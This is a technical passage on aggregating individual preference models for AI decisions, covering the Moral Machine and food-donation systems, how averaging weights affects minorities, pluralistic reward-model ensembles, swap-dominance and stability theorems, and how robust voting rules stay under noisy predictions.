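The second expression roughly doubles with every two options added, and it is only a lower bound. The standard general test, which compares a logit model with the universal logit, needs on the order of n2ⁿ⁻¹ choices, which is 5,120 for ten options and more than ten million for twenty.

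Testing independence is difficult because it can fail in so many ways. Suppose people slightly favour a over b, b over c, and c over a, by the same margin. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so a fitted Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same weight and does not capture the cycle. Seshadri and Ugander's proof constructs many such cycles across the sets, and each cycle can run in either direction. A test must be able to detect every combination of directions, although none of them changes how often an option wins overall.

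Older tests cover fewer kinds of violation. The Hausman-McFadden test, for instance, removes one option and checks whether the estimates for the others change. In simulations, tests of this type often rejected independence when it held, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it didn't.

Testing only pairs takes much less effort, but it cannot reveal a decoy effect, which requires at least three options. The food-donation and Moral Machine answers are all pairwise, so they could reveal a cycle but could not show whether a third option would have changed anyone's mind. To learn that, researchers would have to show people some larger sets as well.

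## Combining many people's models into one

Once every voter has a fitted model, the most direct way to decide is to use each model to rank the available options and then apply a voting rule to the rankings. A car with failed brakes has no time to do this for 1.3 million voters, so Noothigattu and colleagues merge the models in advance into one summary model. This is a Thurstone-Mosteller process, which for the Moral Machine consists of 23 numbers.

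### Averaging the weights

Ideally, the summary model's profile for every option set A would be as close as possible to the average of the voters' own profiles,

Π*(A) = (Π₁(A) + … + Π_N(A)) / N,

where Πᵢ is the model of voter i and N is the number of voters. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find the weights that achieve this, so they match utilities instead.

Voter i's utility for an option x is normal with mean βᵢ·x and variance one half. The average of N independent utilities of this kind is normal with mean β̄·x, where β̄ is the average of the voters' weight vectors, and variance 1/(2N). The summary model's utility for x is normal with mean β·x and variance one half, and the task is to choose β so that it comes as close as possible to the average utility. Noothigattu and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how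 badly one distribution approximates another. For these two distributions it equals

(β̄·x − β·x)² + ½ log N + 1/(2N) − ½.

Only the first term depends on β, and it is zero when β = β̄. The average of the voters' weights is therefore best for every option, including those nobody has compared.

The result is optimal for utilities taken one option at a time. This does not guarantee a good ranking, and a model that is optimal for utilities can rank options very poorly. With the original weights in the food example, the summary model has weights (1.067, −0.767) and ranks a first, as does a Borda count on the three voters' rankings. If voter 1's weights are multiplied by ten, to (20, −5), this voter's utilities for a, b and c become 35, 20 and 45. The voter's ranking is still c, a, b, so the Borda count is unchanged, but the average weights become (7.07, −2.27).

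| Recipient | Average utility, original weights | Average utility, voter 1 multiplied by ten | Borda points in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.37 | 11.87 | 4 |
| b | 1.07 | 7.07 | 3 |
| c | 0.90 | 14.40 | 2 |

The summary model now sends the food to c, which the other two voters rank last. Option c overtakes a once voter 1's weights are 2.4 times as large, so a factor of ten is more than enough.

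Including each voter's noise in the Borda count makes little difference. Option a still wins the count on the average profile, and c's total across the three voters rises only from 2.49 to 2.66. Each voter's influence on the profile is limited because they can't rank c above a more than 100% of the time, whereas utilities have no upper limit.

### What large weights mean

Even if voters who care more should count for more, these weights don't measure how much anyone cares. The model gives every voter's noise the same variance, so the length of a weight vector reflects how consistent the voter's answers are. With weights (2, −0.5), voter 1 picks a over b 93% of the time, and with (20, −5) almost always. If voter 1's feelings and noise both became ten times stronger, voter 1 would still pick a 93% of the time. A volunteer who applies a simple rule without much feeling gets large weights, while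 a donor who agonises over every pair may get small ones.

Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that pooling the answers doesn't reveal how strongly people feel either. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y by a utility gap of 1 and 40% prefer y by a gap of 4. With normally distributed noise, x wins 50.5% of comparisons. It would win just as often if everyone preferred x by a gap of 0.012. Yet average utility is higher for y in the first population and for x in the second. Extra information, such as how long people take to answer, would help.

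When a voter has answered only a few questions, it is hard to tell from the weights even how consistent the voter's answers are. For many Moral Machine voters, the likelihood probably has no maximum at finite weights, so the length of the weight vector depends on the penalty in the fitting program or on when the program stops.

A simple remedy is to scale every voter's weights to the same length before averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this with the weights of stakeholders in organ allocation. It also shows that if each person's estimated vector is within ε of the true one, the average of the estimates is within ε of the true average. In the food example, scaling cancels the factor of ten, and a beats b by 0.68 to 0.65.

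However, scaling the vectors makes the result depend on the units. Suppose the database records distance in units half as long, so every distance doubles and every weight on distance halves. Nobody's preferences have changed, and a plain average would still pick a. But the change of units alters the directions of the scaled vectors, and their average now scores b above a, by 0.76 to 0.58. The designer has to choose a common scale for the features, and that choice can decide who gets the food.

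### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data containing 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters. Of the 23 features, 20 count the characters of each kind who would die, one gives their total number, and the other two record their position and whether they are crossing legally.

To decide a new dilemma, the system uses the averaged weights to score each option and picks the one with the highest score. Because of a property called swap-dominance, that option would be a winner under any common voting rule applied to the summary model's profile.

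Noothigattu and colleagues first measured the loss from averaging in simulations with known weights. With ten features and five options, the summary model's winner matched the Borda winner on the average profile more often as the number of voters grew, reaching 93.9% agreement. Agreement was 96.2% with three options and 94.7% with 20 features.

For the real data, computing 1.3 million profiles would have taken too long, so they estimated the average profile by sampling. They repeatedly drew a voter at random and then a ranking from that voter's model. For each number of options, they compared the Borda winner among the sampled rankings with the summary model's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.

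These figures measure how well the summary model reproduces the fitted models, not how well it predicts people's choices. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together in a new dilemma. If the individual models all misjudge some kind of case in the same way, the summary model will too, and its agreement with them will still be high.

Agreement is also easy to reach when voters are alike. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found that people's weights in the Moral Machine data are fairly similar, and that several very different ways of combining them represent voters well. Voters probably agree on most random dilemmas, such as one where the choice is between killing five people and killing a cat. A match rate of 98% on such cases reveals little about the dilemmas that divide people.

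### What averaging does to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population divided into a majority and a minority, where the minority is a share α of the voters and everyone within a group has the same weights. They assume that all weight vectors have length one, so consistency plays no role, and that the difference between two options' features is equally likely to point in any direction.

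If the two groups' weight vectors are an angle θ apart, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of pairs. The average vector lies between them, at an angle φ from the majority's. The minority wins a disputed pair when the average vector ranks it differently from the majority, which happens in a fraction φ/θ of disputes. The table applies this formula to minorities of two sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
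|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 11% |

The minority wins nearly its proportional share of disputes when the groups disagree moderately. When the groups are almost opposed, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remainder points in the majority's direction. The minority therefore wins the smallest share of disputes when disputes are most common.

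Averaging doesn't necessarily favour the majority when weight vectors differ in length, as they do in fitted models. In the food example, voter 1 is only a third of the population but gets c with the enlarged weights. A small group whose members answer very consistently can likewise outweigh a larger, less consistent one, and one wouldn't deliberately choose either outcome.

Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if the groups can misreport their weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population, or 25° for a 30% minority. In an equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the minority exaggerates as far as it can, the majority exaggerates just enough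 in the other direction to cancel this, and the majority wins every dispute. If the groups' true weights are nearly opposed (155° or more apart for a 30% minority), there is no equilibrium in which each group settles on one report.

The strategic argument holds only if people know which way the average leans and how large the groups are. It hardly applies to the Moral Machine, whose visitors were answering questions on a website built to study human judgment. The few dozen stakeholders of a food rescue could more easily guess one another's positions.

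Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but with two groups, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one voter at random and following that voter's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it is proportional, since a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. But it ignores everyone else, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier economists who thought it left too much to chance.

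Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction that minimises the average squared angle to the voters' weight vectors. If there are two groups and the minority makes up a share α of the voters, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so the ranking sides with the minority on exactly a share α of the pairs on which the groups disagree. For any number of groups, they prove that a group with a share α of the voters agrees with the ranking on at least a share α of all pairs in the long run. The proof requires options spread evenly in all directions, so the choice of units matters here too. The ordinary average can't guarantee any positive fraction of that share, because when two groups are exactly opposed, the minority agrees with the resulting ranking on no pairs.

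This standard is weaker than it sounds, because it counts pairs that nobody disputes. A 30% minority whose weights are at right angles to the majority's agrees with the majority on half of all pairs, so following the majority's weights alone would satisfy the standard. The standard constrains the outcome only when groups are strongly opposed. Baharav and colleagues had to create such disagreement by selecting subsets of their three real datasets, which include the Moral Machine and the food-donation data. On these subsets, the angular mean treated minorities substantially better than the ordinary average did.

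### Keeping every voter's model

A system can avoid all these choices by keeping the voters' models separate until it has to make a decision, as Lee and colleagues do for food donations. Speed is also a weaker reason to combine the models in advance than it was in 2017, at least for the Borda count. A Borda score depends only on how often each option beats each other option, and for a single voter that probability is one value of Φ. For two options and 1.3 million voters, the calculation takes about 30 million multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in well under a second.

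Giving each person a separate model doesn't by itself protect minorities. If the same 51% of voters agree on everything, a rule that picks the most popular option will choose what they want every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules that take account of earlier or later decisions. One of them, proportional approval voting, values a voter's first satisfactory decision at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3, and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the highest total across voters. If 70% of voters always want one thing and 30% another, the majority gets its choice in seven of ten decisions and the minority in three. Proportional approval voting has to know all the decisions in advance, but another rule, Sequential Phragmén, makes them one at a time.

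Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted one Plackett-Luce model for each of 197 countries and generated 100 decisions, each with 100 options. They chose the options to produce disagreement, because most countries had similar preferences among random options. Each country's vote went to the option its model ranked highest. For comparison, they trained one model on equal numbers of answers from every country.

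The single model, though trained on balanced data, matched a plurality vote in 84% of the decisions, so its choices were closer to plurality rule than to a proportional blend of the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. The single model was trained on pooled answers rather than built by averaging weights, so the experiment tests a method similar but not identical to Noothigattu and colleagues' summary.

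Proportional rules usually lower average satisfaction, since the most popular option by definition pleases the most voters. The loss can be small, as on ballots from elections in California and Colorado, where proportional approval voting barely lowered average satisfaction. A more serious objection for moral dilemmas is that the outcome depends on past decisions. Two identical accidents could end differently because the minority was owed a decision in one of them. This seems acceptable for food donations, which recur daily among the same organisations, but hard to defend to the family of someone killed by a car.

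Proportionality within a single ranking avoids the dependence on history. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which combines rankings so that the result agrees with each of them on at least its share of pairs. In Baharav and colleagues' experiments with strong disagreement, the rule did better than the angular mean because it can adapt to each set of options and produce rankings that no fixed weights could. However, nobody can state in advance how the system weighs need against distance. The rule is also proportional across the whole ranking, but only one recipient gets the food.

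### A few models instead of one

As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of a few models. They leave open how to fit the mixture and how to pick a winner from it quickly, because their swap-dominance results would no longer apply.

Language model developers have several versions of this idea, including two that Halpern and colleagues describe. One trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators (the people who compare responses), but a group may have too little data or its members may disagree too much among themselves. The other gives each user a personal model that combines shared components in different proportions, but it may show people only what they already believe.

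Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups or identities. They use only the share of annotators who preferred one response to another, p*. Their ensemble consists of k reward functions r₁, …, rₖ with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to one. It predicts that the share preferring y to z is the total weight of the reward functions that score y higher:

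p̂(y, z) = sum of αⱼ over every j with rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z).

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

An ensemble can meet this requirement and still mispredict preferences about a new option, as the example of the three food-donation voters shows. An ensemble that gives weight 2/3 to the ranking "a, b, c" and 1/3 to "c, b, a" matches their pairwise preferences exactly, with two models instead of three. But no voter holds the second ranking, and a linear formula can produce it only by favouring less need and longer drives. The ensemble would therefore predict that a third of voters prefer a recipient at (2, 1.2) to a, which is equally needy and closer. All three voters actually prefer a.

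More pairs would expose this error, and Halpern and colleagues prove that calibration on a large enough sample extends to new pairs drawn the same way. The ensemble also raises a's share of first choices from one third to two thirds, an error that pairwise data can't correct.

A small ensemble can be accurate for the same reason a small opinion poll can. If we pick k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward functions are therefore enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with every share known, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Halpern and colleagues therefore build their ensembles one reward model at a time. They train the first to predict the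 observed shares, train the next on the remaining errors, then readjust all the weights and repeat.

They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average number of judgments per pair | Average share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
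| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The judgments come from people, except in PersonalLLM, where they come from other models' scores. On prompts held out of training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic model could achieve, even one that always predicted the majority preference. The gains tapered off at around six models. When the models in an ensemble ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, their rankings differed, though least for Reddit.

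The comparison favors ensembles more than it appears to, because a deterministic model has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair, even when people are split. An ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward model and its exact opposite predicts 50% for every pair, and its average error is lower than the best deterministic model's whenever the average majority is below 75%. On these figures, that trivial ensemble would also beat the bound on MultiPref and, barely, on HelpSteer2. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit are better evidence that the method learned which pairs divide people.

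Halpern and colleagues also worry about extreme members of an ensemble, like the formula that favours longer drives. They prove that a designer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose. For an ensemble with an error of 0.01, one version of the theorem allows an increase to 0.19. It also defines an outlier as a reward function whose rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds 50% plus four times the lowest achievable rate. That lowest rate is at least 16% on all four datasets, so the threshold is above 100% and no reward function could qualify.

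A chatbot can use an ensemble of reward functions without resolving the disagreements among them. Developers can train a separate version of the language model on each reward function, then show users several answers, let them choose the version that suits them, or pick a version at random according to the weights. A food donation goes to one recipient, so an ensemble of voters' models still needs a voting rule to choose the recipient.

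## Choosing a winner and keeping choices coherent across option sets

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose the three voters in the food example represent groups that make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population.

| Group | Share | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 40% | c, a, b |
| Voter 2 | 30% | a, b, c |
| Voter 3 | 30% | b, a, c |

Plurality, the rule that picks the option with the most first places, sends the donation to c, which 60% of people rank last. Under a Borda count, option a averages 1.3 points per person, b 0.9 and c 0.8, so a gets the donation. The Copeland rule also picks a, because a beats b by 70% to 30% and c by 60% to 40%. When points are awarded by rank, the winner depends on how much a second place is worth. If a first place earns one point and a second place earns w points, c wins when w is below 1/7 and a wins when w is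 above it.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all the common voting rules select the same option when a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce process generates the preference profile, so in that case there is no need to choose between the rules.

### Why the rules agree under one model

Their theorem covers every voting rule that is neutral and monotonic. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so exchanging the names of two options in every ranking exchanges them in the result. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in some of the rankings never makes it lose and never turns a loser into a winner. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules have both properties. By the theorem, every such rule accepts the option with the highest mean utility.

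The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option c if each ranking with a above c is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and c exchanged. To see this in the example, we can average the three groups' weights in proportion to their size, which gives (1.16, −0.74). The utilities of a, b and c are then 1.58, 1.16 and 1.26, and a Plackett-Luce process turns them into these probabilities:

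| Ranking with a above c | Probability | With a and c exchanged | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 19.9% | c, b, a | 12.1% |
| a, c, b | 22.0% | c, a, b | 18.4% |
| b, a, c | 16.0% | b, c, a | 11.6% |

Every probability on the left is larger than its partner on the right, so a swap-dominates c. It swap-dominates b as well.

The proof begins by showing that this always happens when a has the higher mean. Take two numbers u > v. Either a draws u and c draws v, or the other way round. With normal noise of variance one half, the first case is more likely than the reverse by a factor of

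exp(2(u − v)(μ(a) − μ(c))),

which is at least 1 whenever μ(a) ≥ μ(c). With Gumbel noise of scale 1, the factor is

exp((e^(−v) − e^(−u))(e^(μ(a)) − e^(μ(c)))),

which is also at least 1. The other options' draws are independent of these two, so they don't affect the comparison. Every set of draws that puts a above c therefore has a counterpart, with the two utilities exchanged, that is no more likely. Adding up all the draws that produce a given ranking gives swap-dominance.

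Next, suppose that a swap-dominates c but some neutral and monotonic rule accepts c and rejects a. In the table, "a, b, c" is 7.8 percentage points more probable than "c, b, a". In that excess, we first move c up to just below a, giving "a, c, b". By monotonicity, c still wins and a still loses. We then move a down to last place, giving "c, b, a". Option a must still lose, because if it won now, it would also win after being moved back up.

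Doing the same for the other two rows swaps the two columns of probabilities, which gives the original profile with a and c exchanged. Since c won originally, neutrality requires a to win now, but a has lost at every step. This contradiction shows that any neutral and monotonic rule that accepts c must also accept a.

The option with the highest mean swap-dominates all the others. A voting rule must select at least one option, and if it selects any other option, it must also select this one.

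Only the beginning of the proof uses the normal or Gumbel distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore also state a general version, which applies to any permutation process in which swap-dominance ranks all the alternatives, possibly with ties, and the ranking is consistent across option sets.

The theorem lets a system choose among ten options by computing ten scores and taking the highest. This saves a great deal of computation because the system does not need to work out the probability of any ranking.

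Accepting an option is weaker than choosing it alone, since a rule that always declares a tie between all the options is also neutral and monotonic. A less artificial example is the Bucklin rule, which finds the smallest k at which any option is in the top k of a majority of rankings, and selects every option that has a majority at that k. In the summary profile, no option is first in a majority of rankings, but a is in the top two 76% of the time, c 64% and b 60%. All three tie, unless the rule breaks ties by the size of the majority, in which case a wins.

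The theorem doesn't cover the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, because that rule isn't monotonic. The rule still picks the same winner. Under either process, the option with the highest mean has the most first-place votes among whichever options remain, so the rule never eliminates it.

### What the theorem assumes

In the profile of the three groups, neither a nor c swap-dominates the other. The ranking "c, a, b" has a 40% share and "a, c, b" has none, which favours c, but "a, b, c" has 30% and "c, b, a" has none, which favours a. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the rules can pick different winners. They still do after adding Gumbel noise of scale 1 to each group's choices. With this noise, c comes first 36% of the time and a and b 32% each, so plurality still picks c, while Borda and Copeland still pick a.

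Averaging the groups' weights removes the disagreement before anyone applies a voting rule. The summary model gives a probability of 22% to "a, c, b", which nobody holds, and only 18% to "c, a, b", which 40% of people hold. Plurality applied to this model picks a, with 42% of first places, whereas a plurality vote among the population would pick c, which has the most supporters. Averaging can also help c, because it favours voters with large weights. If the first group's weights were doubled, every rule in the theorem would accept c.

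The noise must also be independent. When a clerk entered option a twice in the earlier example, the remedy gave both entries the same noise draw. If a coin toss then decides which entry ranks higher, each gets half of a's 42% of first places, and plurality picks b, which has 31%. Equal variances matter too, because an option whose utility varies more than the others' can come first most often without having the highest mean.

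### Weaker forms of dominance

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition, and Fioravanti and colleagues ask what happens under two weaker ones:

- Option a majority-dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a.
- Option a position-dominates b if, for every number j, at least as many voters rank a among their top j options as rank b there.

Swap-dominance implies both, but neither implies the other.

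Many well-known rules don't respect majority dominance in general. For example, three voters might have the rankings "a, b, c, d, e", "e, d, a, c, b" and "b, c, d, e, a". Two of the three prefer a to b. Dodgson's rule picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options in the voters' rankings to beat every other option. It chooses b, which needs only one swap. The failure arises from a cycle in which a beats b, b beats d and d beats a. Fioravanti and colleagues show that the Kemeny, Young and minimax rules, and several others, can fail in the same way.

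If a permutation process is consistent and its majority preferences never form a cycle, all these rules accept exactly the options that no other option beats. In the profile of the three groups, the majority ranks a above b above c, so they all pick a without averaging weights.

All rules that award points for each position, including plurality and Borda, respect position dominance. However, position dominance can't compare every pair of options. Option c has more first places than a, by 40% to 30%, but a is in everyone's top two and c is in the top two of only 40%. Neither position-dominates the other, which is why the winner depended on the value of a second place.

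Each condition can produce a complete order and still contradict the other. Fioravanti and colleagues take this example from earlier work:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4/11 | a, b, c |
| 3/11 | b, c, a |
| 2/11 | b, a, c |
| 2/11 | c, a, b |

In total, 6/11 of voters prefer a to b, and the same share prefer a to c. But 5/11 of voters rank b first, compared with 4/11 for a, and 9/11 rank b in their top two, compared with 8/11 for a. Rules based on pairwise majority contests pick a, while plurality and Borda pick b. The weaker conditions therefore admit more profiles, but the designer again has to choose between families of rules.

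Fioravanti and colleagues find that the two orders coincide when utilities are independent and follow any one of the common distributions they consider. The best option then has the highest or lowest parameter, depending on the distribution. For example, it has the lowest rate when utilities are gamma-distributed with a fixed shape.

### Stability

Suppose c wins the donation under plurality voting, and then b withdraws because its freezer is full. The third group's votes now go to a, which beats c by 60% to 40%, so the withdrawal of a losing recipient changes the winner.

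Noothigattu and colleagues call a permutation process and a voting rule stable, as a pair, if this can't happen. Let f(Π(A)) be the set of winners from the option set A, and let B be a smaller set inside A. Stability requires

f(Π(A)) ∩ B = f(Π(B))

whenever the left side isn't empty. In words, if at least one winner is still available, the winners from the smaller set are exactly the old winners that remain. A system that faces many overlapping sets of options would otherwise make choices that are hard to defend side by side.

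Borda isn't stable in general. Suppose half the voters rank five options "x, u, v, y, w" and the other half rank them "y, w, x, u, v". The table shows each option's total points from one voter of each kind.

| Option | From "x, u, v, y, w" | From "y, w, x, u, v" | Total | Total without u and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| u | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| w | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
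| v | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |

Option x wins among all five options, but y wins if the losing options u and v are removed. Both halves rank u and v directly below x, as people would if u and v were slightly worse copies of x. This placement increases x's lead over y from one place to three in the first half's ranking and leaves y's lead unchanged in the other half's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this weakness to clones, which also matters for reward models because their training implicitly applies a Borda count.

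The Copeland winner also switches from x to y when u and v are removed. Among the five options, x beats u and v, while y beats only w. Without u and v, x beats no option and y still beats w.

No rule that follows the majority on pairs can be stable for every profile. If equal numbers of voters hold the rankings "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b", each option loses to one other by two to one. Whichever option the rule accepts from the three, removing the option it beats leaves only the one it loses to, so the rule no longer accepts it.

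Even when swap-dominance ranks all the options, plurality can be unstable. Noothigattu and colleagues give this profile:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, a, c |
| 10% | a, c, b |
| 10% | b, c, a |
| 10% | c, a, b |

Here a swap-dominates b, and both swap-dominate c. Plurality accepts a, as the general theorem requires, but it also accepts b because each has 45% of first places. Without c, a is the only winner, beating b by 55% to 45%, because the people who put c first prefer a to b. Plurality counts only first places, so that preference has no effect while c is an option.

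Borda and Copeland avoid this because they turn any strict swap-dominance into a strict lead. Under Borda, a ranking that puts *a* above *b* by *k* places adds *k* points to *a*'s lead over *b*, and the same ranking with the two swapped subtracts *k* points. Weighted by probability, the pair changes *a*'s lead by *k* times the first ranking's probability minus the second's. If *a* swap-dominates *b*, no such pair reduces the lead, and if *b* does not also swap-dominate *a*, at least one pair increases it.

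For Copeland, suppose b beats a third option c. Swapping a and b in a ranking with b above c above a gives a ranking with a above c above b that is at least as probable, so a also beats c. Since a beats b as well, a has at least one more win than b.

Under a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, Borda and Copeland therefore accept only the options with the highest mean utility. Removing other options doesn't change these means, so a winner that remains available still wins. Plurality is also stable under both models, because a higher mean always brings strictly more first places. The example above requires a profile that neither model can produce.

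Stability does not apply when the alternatives themselves change. Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that should make the same decision with three passengers as with two, but changing the number of passengers changes the options' features, so the car is choosing between different alternatives. Stability also does not guarantee good decisions, since a system that always chose the nearest recipient would be perfectly stable.

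### Voting on predicted preferences

When a system keeps every voter's model, the voting rule matters again, and it is applied to predictions that may be wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, ask which rules would give the same result on people's true rankings as on noisy predictions of them. They prove that Borda is robust in this sense and that a large family of rules based on majority contests is not.

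They assume that each voter has a true ranking, and that the predicted ranking is drawn independently from a Mallows model centred on that true ranking. As before, the probability of a ranking that differs from the centre on d pairs is proportional to φᵈ. The Mallows model usually describes many people's attempts to find one correct ranking, but here each voter has a separate correct ranking and the errors come from the learning algorithm.

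The noise parameter φ has to come from the model's measured accuracy β, the share of comparisons it predicts correctly, which was about 0.9 for the food donations. This is harder than it looks, because options far apart in a voter's ranking are easier to put in order than neighbours. Kahng and colleagues therefore treat β as the accuracy for a voter's first and κ-th options, which gives

β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

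The table solves this equation for an accuracy of 90%.

| κ | φ | Chance of reversing two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 46% |

If the test pairs were typically 20 places apart in the ranking, a model with 90% accuracy on them would be close to guessing between recipients ranked next to each other. Randomly chosen pairs are usually at least that far apart when there are hundreds of possible recipients.

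The Borda theorem applies to two options whose average scores in the true profile differ by at least 2s. For any β above one half and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that, if s ≥ Tκ log κ, Borda with n voters ranks the two options correctly with probability at least 1 − εⁿ. The probability of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

This is because large errors are rare and independent. A Mallows draw moves a given option up by s or more places with probability at most φˢ/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moving it down. To reverse the pair, at least one of the two options has to move by an average of s places across all voters, which would take many large errors in the same direction.

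The guarantee is loose in practice. With κ = 10 and ε = 1/2, the condition in the proof requires a gap of about 54 places in average rank, so a short list can't meet it. Borda did better in simulations. Kahng and colleagues generated profiles of 100 voters and 40 options, added noise with φ between 0.1 and 0.9, and counted how often Borda reversed a pair. When all the true rankings came from one Mallows model, Borda reversed no pairs for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.9 it reversed nearly half of the closest pairs, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap in scores grew. The pattern was similar when some of the voters came from a group with the opposite central ranking. The simulations tested only Borda, so they don't show that it does better than other rules.

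### Why majority contests can go wrong

The negative theorem covers pairwise-majority-consistent rules. When the majority preferences between all pairs form a ranking without ties or cycles, these rules return that ranking. Copeland and Kemeny are two such rules.

Kahng and colleagues prove the result by constructing a profile with two groups. With φ = 1/2 and five options, a majority of about 60% rank p first and q second, while the other 40% rank q first and p last. Both groups rank the remaining three options in the same order. The noise reverses p and q in a third of the majority's predicted rankings, because the majority ranks them next to each other. The minority ranks them four places apart, so the noise reverses them in only 11% of its predicted rankings.

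| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring p to q | 60% | 44% |
| Borda score of p | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| Borda score of q | 3.40 | 2.82 |

A clear true majority for p becomes an observed majority for q. Adding voters makes this reversal more likely, because the observed share concentrates around 44%. The theorem shows that such profiles exist for every φ between 0 and 1 and for any number of options from three up, with true majorities that stay a fixed distance from 50%.

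Borda keeps the same order in this example, but it ranks q above p even without noise, contrary to the majority. It does so because the minority ranks q further above p than the majority ranks p above q, which is also why noise favours q. Whether Borda's stability is an advantage here depends on whether p should have won. Robustness measures only whether errors change a rule's result, so a rule that ignored the votes would be perfectly robust.

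Borda can also make systematic mistakes when scores are very close. With the same noise and five options, suppose everyone ranks q second, 75.5% of voters rank p first, and the rest rank p last. The true scores are 3.02 for p and 3.00 for q, but the predicted scores average 2.59 for p and 2.60 for q. In a large enough population, Borda would almost certainly rank q above p. Only tiny leads are vulnerable, though. A lead of 0.04 would be safe here, while noise can overturn majorities of up to 70% in the two-group example.

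Profiles on which Copeland fails so badly may be uncommon. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) added the same kind of noise to simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates. They measured the noise level at which the original winner began to win less than half the time, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (completely random rankings). When the original votes came from a single Mallows model, Copeland and Borda were the most robust rules and plurality was the least. Even when the original votes were completely random, this threshold averaged about 0.4 for Copeland, Borda and Bucklin, compared with 0.2 for plurality and the single transferable vote.

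The order of the rules by robustness changed when, on average, half the voters ranked the candidates in the opposite order to the rest. Plurality and the single transferable vote could then be more robust than Copeland or Borda. Boehmer and colleagues think this counts against plurality and the single transferable vote, because a winner decided by a slight difference in the sizes of the two camps shouldn't be hard to dislodge.

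Small changes in the rankings can also change a close result under scoring rules. The 2007 Formula One champion won by one point. With an average of five random swaps between neighbouring finishers over the season, he would have lost the title 22% of the time. A system that uses predicted votes could report such narrow margins instead of presenting every winner with the same confidence.

Kahng and colleagues chose Borda for the food-donation system partly because it is easy to explain. When a dispatcher clicks on a recommended recipient, the system shows its average position in the predicted rankings of donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. It also highlights features on which the recipient stands out, such as being the eighth closest.

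### Errors that voters share

The argument for Borda assumes that errors are independent across voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, show that this assumption can fail badly when language models predict votes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the age, gender, race, education, ideology and political interest of survey respondents, and asked how each person had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections.

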